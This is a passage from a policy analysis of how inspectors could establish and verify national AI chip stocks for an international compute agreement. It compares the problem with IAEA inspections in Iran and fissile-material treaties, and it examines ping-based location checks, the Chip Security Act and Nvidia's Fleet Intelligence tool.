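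A chip agreement could suffer the same two kinds of loss. Inspectors who lost access to a data centre for six months could return with the old list and look for the chips on it. But if they lost access to a chip factory for six months, they would have no list of the chips made in that time. They could estimate output from the factory's memory purchases and its customers' records, but the estimate would contain errors. If inspectors cannot cover every site, they should therefore give up data centres before factories.

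Whether monitoring lasts also depends on its legal basis. Iran's safeguards agreement covers its uranium and remains in force, so the IAEA can still demand access to it. The monitoring of centrifuge production came from the 2015 deal and ended when Iran stopped honoring that deal. Negotiators of a chip agreement should put factory monitoring in the part that is hardest to leave.

### The repair proposed in 2026

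*Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) sets out how a new agreement might rebuild both accounts. Schiff works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

For the centrifuges, Iran would declare what it had made, assembled and moved since February 2021, where the surviving centrifuges were, and whether it had built any undeclared plants. Inspectors would then count and tag the rotors, the bellows and the machines that make them. They would also visit the workshops, compare the declaration with purchase records for parts and raw materials, and interview the people involved. If Iran had bought enough carbon fibre for 3,000 rotors but declared only 2,000, it would have to show what happened to the remaining fibre.

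Iran would declare every movement of the uranium since June 2025 and give the location, quantity and chemical form of the material at each level of enrichment. Inspectors would check the declaration against transport records and by visiting suspected stores. Schiff proposes that Iran receive some financial relief only when it takes particular steps, such as letting inspectors verify the enriched uranium.

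She expects the centrifuge account to remain incomplete even if Iran cooperates fully. The strikes probably destroyed some records, and attackers have killed several scientists who knew the programme. Iran also probably divided the work so that few people knew all of it. Even Iran's government may no longer know how many centrifuges the country made.

Schiff argues that even an imperfect declaration is useful because it gives inspectors an initial inventory to test and makes concealment harder. Without a declaration, an inspector who finds 300 centrifuges in a tunnel learns only that they exist. If Iran has declared 1,200 spares in two named warehouses, the discovery contradicts that declaration, and an invoice or a technician's account of a third warehouse might contradict it too. North Korea's 1992 declaration was similarly useful because it claimed a single plutonium separation, which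 inspectors could compare with residues of different ages.

A weak declaration may become the accepted baseline simply because nobody has a better one. Governments that have lifted sanctions because of it will be reluctant to reopen the question. The declaring state can also match its figures to what it thinks others already know, or keep them too vague to contradict. An estimate that Iran has "roughly a thousand" spare machines, for example, would be hard to disprove, so Schiff's argument is strongest for a declaration that names places, dates and serial numbers.

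Nobody has tried the plan. Schiff wrote it for talks under a US–Iranian memorandum signed in June 2026, which allowed 60 days to reach a nuclear deal. Her article appeared on 5 July, and President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak.

### Why Iran refuses access

Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement that November. Since then it has mainly argued that inspections are neither safe nor legally required during a war. In a letter of 2 February 2026, quoted by the IAEA, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel began a second round of attacks at the end of that month.

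In August Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that inspectors could not visit damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. In September Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi, set out the legal case in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026). He says that Iran has not suspended its obligations but is unable to perform them, and he cites the articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on impossibility of performance and fundamental change of circumstances. He points out that the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and he blames the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge.

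Danger alone is unlikely to explain the refusal, although the safety argument has some force and the IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Inspectors worked at the Bushehr site in June 2026 with Iran's cooperation, after Iran had reported attacks there in March and April. Yet in the period its June report covers, the IAEA had no access to any of the ten other declared facilities that it lists as unaffected by the 2025 strikes. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

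In November the conditions became more political. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. On 29 November Eslami said the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites unless it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

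Nothing suggests that the position had changed by December 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites for almost 18 months, and that their only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at Bushehr. In September the board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The agency's November report said it could not conclude "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material" (quoted in Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), which does not mean it had found any diversion. *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds blog post apparently from December, describes the same deadlock and adds that Iran sees inspections during the war as a way to gather intelligence for further attacks.

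A state whose data centres had been attacked could raise all of these objections. The parties to a chip agreement could remove at least one by writing the protocol for inspecting damaged sites before any site is damaged. They could also store copies of the chip lists in a third country, so that inspectors would still have the figures they need for a recount if a bomb or fire destroyed the originals.

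### After a break at a data centre

The procedure should depend on what failed. Suppose inspectors arrive at the 10,000-chip site and find a broken seal on the cage, which should hold 200 spares. They first check the cage's camera recordings. If the recordings are complete and show that nobody went in, the seal probably broke by accident and the earlier count stands. If the camera was off as well, they read the identities of all 200 chips, which one team could do in a day, and fit a new seal.

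A month without access to the whole site is more serious. On the first day back, inspectors should freeze all chip movements into, out of and within the site until they have finished. The chips can keep running, so the owner loses little. The freeze should also cover the owner's other sites nearby, from which it could borrow chips to fill empty slots. Before the count begins, the owner should submit a new list and copies of its repair logs, delivery notes and door records, so that it has less chance to adjust its story to what the inspectors find.

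The inspectors next recount the chips at the site, checking the identity of each one. Five teams, each checking 200 chips a day, would need ten days for all 10,000. Suppose they find 9,950 chips, of which 9,900 were on the old list and 50 were not. A simple count would show 50 missing, but comparing identities shows that 100 have gone and 50 have arrived.

Reconciling these changes with the records might produce the following account:

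| Chips missing from the old list | Owner's explanation | Outside evidence | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Sent to the manufacturer for repair | Manufacturer confirms 58 | 2 |
| 25 | Scrapped on site | None | 25 |
| 15 | None | None | 15 |

The inspectors would also ask the manufacturer to confirm that it delivered the 50 new chips. The 25 scrapped chips should stay on the account until the owner produces the remains, because nobody saw them destroyed. That leaves 42 chips unexplained.

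The inspectors should then widen the sample at the owner's other sites, even where the seals held. Suppose those sites have 30,000 chips, and the routine check covers 297 of them, enough for a 95 per cent chance of detecting that 300 are missing. For the same chance of detecting that 30 are missing, inspectors would need to check about 2,850, which would take one team a little over 14 days. If the wider sample also revealed missing chips, the inspectors would have reason to recount those sites in full.

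After the recount, inspectors can fit new tags and seals and start a new record from that date. They should not present it as a continuation of the old one, because a chip that is in its slot today may have spent three weeks of the missing month in another building, and a count would not show that it had been moved.

A recount also cannot show what the chips were doing during the gap. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If they were H100s running at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, they could complete ten training runs of 10^24 operations or one of 10^25, but only about 1 per cent of a run of 10^27. Electricity bills might show whether the chips were busy, but not what they were working on. The inspectors' report should therefore list both 42 unexplained chips and up to 7.2 million chip-hours of unverified use for the month.

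## Checking where chips are, and which chips can answer

Seals, cameras and recounts all need people on site. Many newer AI chips can help prove their location over a network, which would let inspectors check hundreds of thousands of them remotely in a day. Researchers developed this method for export controls, to catch chips on their way to China, and it is better suited to that than to checking a starting inventory.

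### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification, also known as ping-based verification, uses *landmark servers*, which are computers at places the inspectors know. It also needs a chip with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed them. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a long random number and notes the time.
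2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on file.
4. The server halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds, the calculation is:

12 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,200 kilometres

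The chip is therefore no more than 1,200 kilometres from the server, though it could be much closer. Indirect cable routes, network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay, which the calculation counts as distance. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore, could in theory reply in 3 milliseconds but might well take 12. Since congestion only adds time, the server can repeat the challenge and use the fastest reply.

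In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip answers a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds, it cannot be in Hainan or mainland China, because the southern tip of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A careful inspector would also allow for a radio relay, because radio waves cover about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Even then, the signal could travel at most 1,800 kilometres each way, which is not far enough to reach Hainan.

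It is harder to verify which country a chip is in when it is near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was in Vietnam. Using several servers in different directions narrows down the location, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

Satellite positioning is far more precise than the delay-based method, but its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer notes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, concludes that the delay-based method is precise enough for export controls and hard to fool.

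A chip agreement would need more precision than that, because a declaration lists the hall and rack each chip is in, while export officials want to know the country. A circle with a radius of 1,200 kilometres around Shanghai includes Beijing, so a state could move 5,000 chips from a declared hall in Shanghai to an undeclared hall in Beijing without failing the check.

Inspectors could put a sealed server inside each declared site, so close to the chips that most of the delay comes from signing. Every millisecond of signing time still adds 100 kilometres to the estimated distance. Inspectors could subtract the usual signing time, but if an owner made the chip sign faster, the chip could be farther away than they calculated. Remote checks are therefore good for detecting long moves, but inspectors would still need tags and visits to confirm which building a chip is in.

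### Slow replies and stolen keys

An owner can delay a reply but can't send one early, because nobody can sign a random number before receiving it. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't appear to be in Malaysia, though a chip in Kuala Lumpur can appear to be farther away than it is. If its owner added 20 milliseconds to the 12, the limit would grow to 3,200 kilometres, which includes much of southern China.

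If a state moved a few chips, it could hide their slower replies by delaying the replies from all its chips, perhaps by routing them through a security filter. An agreement should therefore set a maximum delay for each site and treat persistently slow replies as grounds for a visit.

The weak point is the chip's private key. If someone copies it to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer can give prompt, correctly signed replies while the chip itself works offline in Shanghai. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key.

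Each chip has its own key, so a cheat who wanted to hide 60,000 chips would have to extract 60,000 keys without damaging the chips. That might stop a smuggler, but a government with its own laboratories might manage it. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would make extraction easy for anyone.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. They report recognising chips again with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. In a stock of a million chips, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms each time inspectors checked every chip. Inspectors would also have to record each chip's fingerprint when they knew the chip was genuine, so they would have to find it first.

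### Enrolment is another starting inventory

A server can challenge only the chips enrolled with it. Somebody has to enrol each chip by entering its public key, owner and expected location, and the resulting list has the same weakness as any other declaration.

In the state with 500,000 declared chips and 60,000 hidden ones, suppose 350,000 of the declared chips can sign messages and their owners enrol them all. In the first week, 343,000 reply from a plausible distance and 7,000 do not reply. The inspectors have good evidence about the 343,000 but have learned nothing about the 150,000 declared chips that cannot sign. The check does not detect the 60,000 hidden chips either, because no server sends them challenges they could fail to answer.

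It is unclear why the 7,000 chips did not answer. Some will be broken or switched off, and others will be spares in boxes. Some may be on a classified network that blocks outside traffic, and a few may be in another country. Avellar (2026) notes in the IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method shows little while chips are in shipment or storage, which is when smugglers often take them.

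Inspectors can still use silence to decide which chips to check. Suppose thieves have taken 1,000 of the 350,000 enrolled chips and keep them offline. By the sampling formula in the section on balancing the books, inspectors would have to check about 1,050 chips chosen at random from the whole list for a 95 per cent chance of including a stolen one, but only 20 if they chose from the 7,000 silent chips.

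That saving depends on the keys staying secret. If the thieves had copied all 1,000 keys, every stolen chip would seem to reply from the right place, and inspectors who visited only silent chips would never find the theft. Inspectors should therefore keep checking some of the chips that reply, and should read each chip's identity on site. Owners should also have a deadline, say two weeks, to bring a silent chip online or show it to an inspector.

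Inspectors could also compare the enrolled list with manufacturers' key records. Every data-centre GPU that Nvidia makes carries a digital certificate from the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register. A manufacturer that issues certificates should be able to list their public keys. Suppose such a list showed that buyers in the state had received 420,000 chips with keys. If the owners had enrolled 350,000 and inspectors had watched 20,000 being destroyed, inspectors would have 50,000 left to trace, each with a known identity.

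This could reveal hidden chips that a state had bought openly. Smuggled chips would be listed under a buyer in another country, so inspectors would notice them only if that country had joined the agreement and its chip owners had enrolled.

### Old chips and Chinese chips

The chips most likely to be in doubt at the start of an agreement are also the least able to support remote checks. The table shows the state of these checks at the end of 2026.

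| Chips | Support for remote checks |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (such as the A100) | Not covered by Nvidia's monitoring tool; Nvidia was exploring a location feature in December 2025 |
| Nvidia Hopper (such as the H100) | Covered by the tool, but without signed proof of identity |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Covered, with signed proof of identity |
| Huawei Ascend, Google TPU and others | Would need keys and software from their own makers |

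The details of Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, come from TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian report. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes the earlier plan to start with Blackwell because it has more extensive security features.

The limit for Hopper seems to come more from the product than from the hardware. Transformer reports that developers have already demonstrated the delay-based method on H100s. It also quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who says Nvidia's documentation shows that the processors already contain the necessary key. Nvidia could probably extend signed checks to these chips with a software update, but owners would have to install it.

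Fleet Intelligence in its present form would give signed proof of identity for almost none of the chips that China could declare without admitting to smuggling. By the middle figures in the earlier estimate of China's stock, domestic chips made up 40 per cent of its capacity and smuggled chips, whose owners have strong reasons not to enrol them, another 38 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent came from Nvidia's official sales, and nearly all of those chips were Ampere or Hopper models.

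A manufacturer that puts a private key into a chip may be able to keep a copy. The United States would suspect Huawei of doing so on the Chinese government's orders, and Beijing could suspect Nvidia of the same. For new chips, inspectors from both sides could watch the production line while each chip generated its own key internally, but it's too late to do this for chips already in use.

For the rest of the older stock, inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers, tags and return visits, or fit each chip with Scher and Thiergart's tamper-proof enclosure, which could give the chip a new key.

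### Inspections, sworn statements and signals

The fullest comparison of methods comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Their 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*, covers five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes the delay-based method. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

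The CSET researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. In every scenario, delay-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

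That result is strong, but it concerns only diversion. The simulation counted chips that had left their approved locations, which an exporter knows because it sold the chips. An inspector checking a first declaration also has to consider chips with no approved location. The number of scenarios offers limited reassurance, because a wrong assumption shared by all of them would affect every result. Feldgoise says that delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious cases.

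Sworn statements are not among CSET's five methods, though American legislators have considered accepting them. The table sets them beside three of the others.

| Method | Main cost | What it establishes | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | A manager's time | Who is liable if the statement is false | Lie |
| Video inspection | Staff time at both ends | What the camera showed | Stage the scene or fake the video |
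| Physical inspection | Travel and skilled staff | Which chips were present that day | Move chips before or after the visit |
| Delay-based check | Servers and software | The greatest possible distance of each key that replies | Copy the key |

A sworn statement is easy to produce but is weak evidence of where a chip is. It makes a named person liable, which may deter an employee of a private company if their government would prosecute a lie, but not if their government ordered it. Under an agreement between states, sworn statements would be useful mainly because inspectors might later find an invoice or a former employee's account that contradicts them.

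Remote checks are cheap once the chips can take part. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That would be 50 cents to $2.50 per chip annually if the servers covered five million chips. The H100 demonstration used rented Google servers, so renting might lower the cost. Colleagues of Grunewald at IAPS think the software update might cost under a million dollars.

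A team that read 200 chip identities a day would need 25,000 working days to check five million chips once. Inspectors would take samples instead, which is much less work, but a sample mainly shows whether chips are missing. A remote check of the whole list can be run daily and can show which chips have stopped replying.

Avellar thinks on-site visits cost too much for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. She would start with delay-based checks, then send someone or ask for a video tour if the signals looked wrong. Video is weaker evidence than a visit because an owner can stage it or fake the feed with AI. Starting with delay-based checks makes sense for enrolled chips, but inspectors would have to start with visits for the rest of a declared stock, because they would have no signals to follow up.

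### The Chip Security Act

No country yet requires location verification for AI chips. The attempt that has progressed furthest is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would also require chip companies to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

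Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft bill: inspections of facilities, statements from companies, and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill would not necessarily require remote checks. If the department chose statements, the law could take effect without anyone checking the location of any chip.

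The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) also expects the rules to rely on some mix of audits, legal statements and trackers. It estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could handle licences and reports but could not inspect the world's data centres, so exporters or their auditors would do most of the checking.

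*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and criticizes it on two points, though Rehman disclaims legal expertise. The text calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, whereas a useful inspection comes at random or at short notice. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The first criticism is sound, for the same reason that inspectors should draw their samples on arrival.

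The bill's scope matters more for a starting inventory. The committee's text applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would seem to miss chips that were already abroad when the rule took effect and never changed hands, as well as chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. The law could slow the growth of a hidden stock, but it would reveal little about the stock that existed before it.

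The chip industry has fought the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked for a full technical review before any legislation, according to Transformer. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia staff had assured him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America, which relays the interview, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

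It is hard to call location verification "infeasible" after the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's release of a tool that estimates locations. "Untested" is partly fair, because nobody has shown that the method works on millions of chips or withstands a determined attempt to steal keys. Export officials can tolerate some failures, since a check that catches half of the smugglers still makes smuggling harder. But under a chip agreement, the opponent could be a state with years to prepare.

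In mid-November, senators were considering this bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Rehman expected negotiators to release the final text in December. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that using the defence bill to pass the proposal is stifling debate about it.

### Backdoors and kill switches

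China's government has a different objection. In mid-2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors.

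In a delay-based check, a chip can sign a random number without revealing the data it is processing, and the server learns only the chip's maximum distance from it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors.

Beijing's suspicion is still reasonable in one respect, because few governments would let a foreign company gather detailed operating data from their laboratories. A participating chip has to run software and connect to a server that somebody else controls, and Fleet Intelligence collects far more than a location check requires. It records how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how hot they run, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian report.

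In an agreement between rivals, both sides would more easily accept a small program that only signs challenges, particularly if they could read its code. Chips on classified networks could answer a server inside the building, and inspectors from both sides would seal the server and visit it.

### Fleet Intelligence: 100,000 chips out of 20 million

Nvidia has begun to introduce location checks through its contracts. It announced the software behind Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre operators, and made it generally available in May 2026. Operators install a small program that sends readings from their servers to Nvidia's cloud service. The tool cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it.

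Nvidia has since made that harder. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, and that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

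Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, which quotes the press release, gives the purpose as letting customers verify the identity and location of their products for Commerce Department audits. TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would establish locations during an audit.

Reports disagree about what Nvidia can see. CafeF describes signed readings going to an Nvidia server for checking. TechCrunch, as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, says the tool gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own. Both could be true if the readings are stored on Nvidia's machines but belong to the customer's account. If the customer decides what to show, an inspector can audit only the chips that the customer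 chose to enrol.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million leading AI chips. That total includes other companies' chips, but even if Nvidia made only half of it, the tool would cover about 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave alone had roughly five times as many chips as the tool covers.

The new requirement should raise the figure, perhaps quickly. It will still leave out the United States, as well as owners elsewhere that are not neoclouds, such as universities, governments and companies with their own data centres. It will also leave out chips that smugglers have already sold in China, because their owners have no contract with Nvidia to lose.

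Enrolment could have given investigators more information about the Blackwell rack that reporters traced to a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which built the rack, said on 30 November that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If that customer had enrolled the servers on arrival, they would have stopped replying when someone unplugged them for the journey, and investigators would have had a date and a list of identities. If the customer had never enrolled them, Fleet Intelligence would have shown nothing unusual. To detect the missing enrolment, Nvidia would have to compare the chips it ships with those its customers enrol, and ask about every chip that appears on only one list.

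## Rules that depend less on the starting figure

Production records, searches and remote checks would still leave the size of the starting stock very uncertain. Negotiators could make this uncertainty matter less by choosing rules that inspectors can enforce without an exact figure.

### Controlling only new chips

An agreement could control only chips made after the starting date, so nobody would need to know how many existed before. Inspectors at the few factories that make AI chips would register each new chip and track it to a monitored building.

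Diplomats have argued about a similar rule for nuclear material since the 1990s. A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, appointed the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find out what its members wanted the treaty to cover. According to the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2023), the main debate in his consultations was about existing stocks. The mandate that members agreed in March 1995 calls for a ban on production but, according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, does not prevent states from raising the question of stocks during negotiations.

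Pakistan had insisted that the mandate include limits on stocks, as the physicists Mian and Nayyar recount in the Arms Control Association's *Playing the Nuclear Game*. In 2006 its ambassador, Masood Khan, wanted states to place material under safeguards, starting with those that had the most, until the remaining stocks were "equalized at the lowest level possible". In May 2009, with Pakistan's assent, the conference adopted its first programme of work in ten years and set up a group to negotiate the treaty. Five years later the talks had not begun. Ambassador Zamir Akram said in June 2014 that Pakistan opposed a treaty limited to future production because India had the larger stock, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). He also objected that supplier countries had lifted nuclear trade sanctions on India but not on Pakistan.

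Some nuclear-armed states take the opposite position and refuse to include stocks. UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017) notes that one argument against including them is that past production is difficult to verify. It puts the world's stock at about 1,800 tonnes, of which Russia and the United States hold 86 per cent. UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (2024) treats the question as undecided. It expects states to eliminate existing stocks by releasing material from their weapons programmes, voluntarily or under disarmament agreements, whatever the treaty covers.

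Negotiations over a chip agreement could stall for the same reason as those over a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, which Pakistan opposes because it would preserve India's larger stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 and China has about 10 per cent. A ban on new chips that left existing ones alone would preserve that ratio, so China would have a similar objection. Registering new chips without limiting their number would be easier for China to accept, since it could still catch up.

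Old chips are less of a problem than old plutonium. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, while most chips will be obsolete or broken within a decade or so. Until then, the owners of old chips could use them without any checks.

Inspectors would also have trouble telling whether the chips they found were legal. If they found 5,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse, the owner could say the chips were legal because they were made before the starting date. Inspectors might be able to disprove this if the manufacturer introduced that chip model after the date. If the model was in production both before and after the date, they would need the manufacturer's serial number records. Those records should exist for Nvidia's chips, but a state that designs and makes its own chips could alter its records.

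Controlling only new chips verifies how much the stock has grown but leaves the starting stock unverified. It makes sense as a first step when the parties cannot agree on a declaration, because every month without controls adds more untracked chips. It could be enough by itself only if the existing chips were too few to break the agreed training limit, but every major AI power already has enough chips to break the limit in any of the published proposals.

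### Closing part of the stock and checking it later

A state may be willing to declare how many chips it has but refuse to let inspectors into its military data centres. Nuclear-armed states have the same objection to inspections of their warheads. *Deferred Verification*, by Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers, suggests postponing inspections instead of giving them up.

One approach divides a country's nuclear complex into two segments. The closed segment contains warheads, warhead parts and any other material the state wants to keep from view. The open segment contains everything else, including all the plants that can produce weapons material. Inspectors work throughout the open segment but stay out of the closed one. On the first day, the state declares an exact total for the closed segment, and it may not add material to that segment afterwards. Inspectors measure any material that leaves.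 Once the closed segment is empty, they compare the total removed with the original declaration and go inside to check that nothing remains.

An exact total is possible because the owner of a warhead probably knows its plutonium content to the gram. The errors are in the open segment, where material has gone into pipes and waste. British auditors, for example, found 21.86 tonnes of highly enriched uranium when the records implied 21.64 tonnes. Podvig and Rodgers would let states correct their figures for the open segment without penalty. The United States has already had to make such a correction, raising its figure for highly enriched uranium production from 994 tonnes, which relied on management reports, to 1,045 tonnes after analysing its accounts.

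Suppose a state declares 500,000 chips, including 80,000 in closed military data centres. It removes chips from these centres at a steady rate of 20,000 a year, and inspectors read each chip's identity as it comes out. If the declaration is true, the centres will be empty of chips after four years and the removals will total 80,000. The table shows what would happen if the declaration were false.

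| What the state really has | What inspectors would find | When |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 chips in the closed segment | The state runs out with 10,000 still on the books | Midway through year four |
| 90,000 chips in the closed segment | 10,000 chips remain after the books reach zero | End of year four, if the chips are still inside |
| 80,000 in the closed segment and 60,000 in an undeclared building | The closed account balances | Only when someone finds the building |

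Podvig and Rodgers see no benefit to a state in declaring more than it has. A state could benefit from over-declaring chips, however, because it could smuggle in 10,000 later and present them as part of the original 80,000. To prevent this, the state should commit to a sealed list of chip identities on the first day, using a cryptographic escrow like the one designed for North Korea. The list could not include chips the state had yet to acquire. This safeguard is not available for plutonium, which has no serial numbers.

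Declaring too little is the greater danger. Podvig and Rodgers give two reasons why under-declaring might fail. Inspectors would compare the declaration with the history of production, and they would find any surplus when the closed segment opened. Both reasons are weaker for chips. The earlier estimate of China's stock has a range of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so it could not reveal an error of 10,000. A state could also remove the surplus chips before the segment opened unless someone watched the exits.

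A state could also use the closed segment to hide an undeclared building. In the nuclear proposal, the state does not have to say in advance which sites are closed, so inspectors find out as they extend their work. If they came across the building with 60,000 chips, the state could say it was closed and turn them away. The segment would then hold 140,000 chips instead of the declared 80,000, but inspectors might not be able to prove it for years. In a chip agreement, the sealed list should therefore include the address of every closed site.

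The state also controls when the final check happens. It could remove 79,000 chips and keep the last 1,000 in the closed site indefinitely, so that the check never took place. Podvig and Rodgers expect nuclear verification to take decades in the larger programmes and think political relations would take even longer to improve. Chip owners have more reason to empty a building, because they typically replace chips after three to six years, as Epoch AI estimates. An agreement could set a deadline for opening each site according to the age of its chips.

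The same short life makes the ban on additions harder to accept, because a military that could not add new chips would soon have outdated computers. If the parties allowed replacements, inspectors would have to check each new chip and watch an old one being removed. The parties would also have to limit total computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, so that faster replacements did not increase it.

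The most serious difference is that chips produce compute while the segment is closed. A plutonium account needs to show only that the material is still there. The 80,000 chips in the example, whose number falls steadily to zero over four years, would supply about 160,000 chip-years. If they were H100s, that would be enough for two training runs of 10^27 operations, the highest limit in the published proposals. Inspectors could confirm in the fifth year that the state had told the truth about its chips and still not know whether it had used them to break the agreement.

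Electricity meters at the fences of the closed sites would help. At roughly one megawatt per 1,000 chips, the sites should draw no more than 80 MW at the start, so a reading of 90 MW would be a reason to ask questions four years early. Meters could also confirm that the chips were switched off, if the parties had agreed to that, but they would not show what running chips were calculating.

Deferred verification would suit a state that uses a few thousand chips for classified work and will accept a deadline for opening the sites. Until the sites open, the other parties should assume that all the chips there could be used for forbidden training, and limit the number of chips accordingly.

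Podvig and Rodgers acknowledge that inspectors could never be sure of uncovering a deliberate deception, but argue that the deceiver could not be sure of success either, because its false figures would have to survive years of scrutiny. The IAEA has successfully used old records in a smaller case, Canada's. Canada separated about 17 kilograms of plutonium between 1949 and 1954, and later made about 250 kilograms in spent fuel for the United States. It gave the IAEA more than 300,000 pages of records, and the agency took about five years to conclude that Canada had no undeclared nuclear material.

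### Banning every unregistered chip

If some unregistered chips are legal, inspectors who find one have to work out whether it is legal. An agreement could avoid this by requiring owners to register every AI chip, whatever its age. Inspectors could then prove a breach by finding one unregistered chip, without knowing how many others existed.

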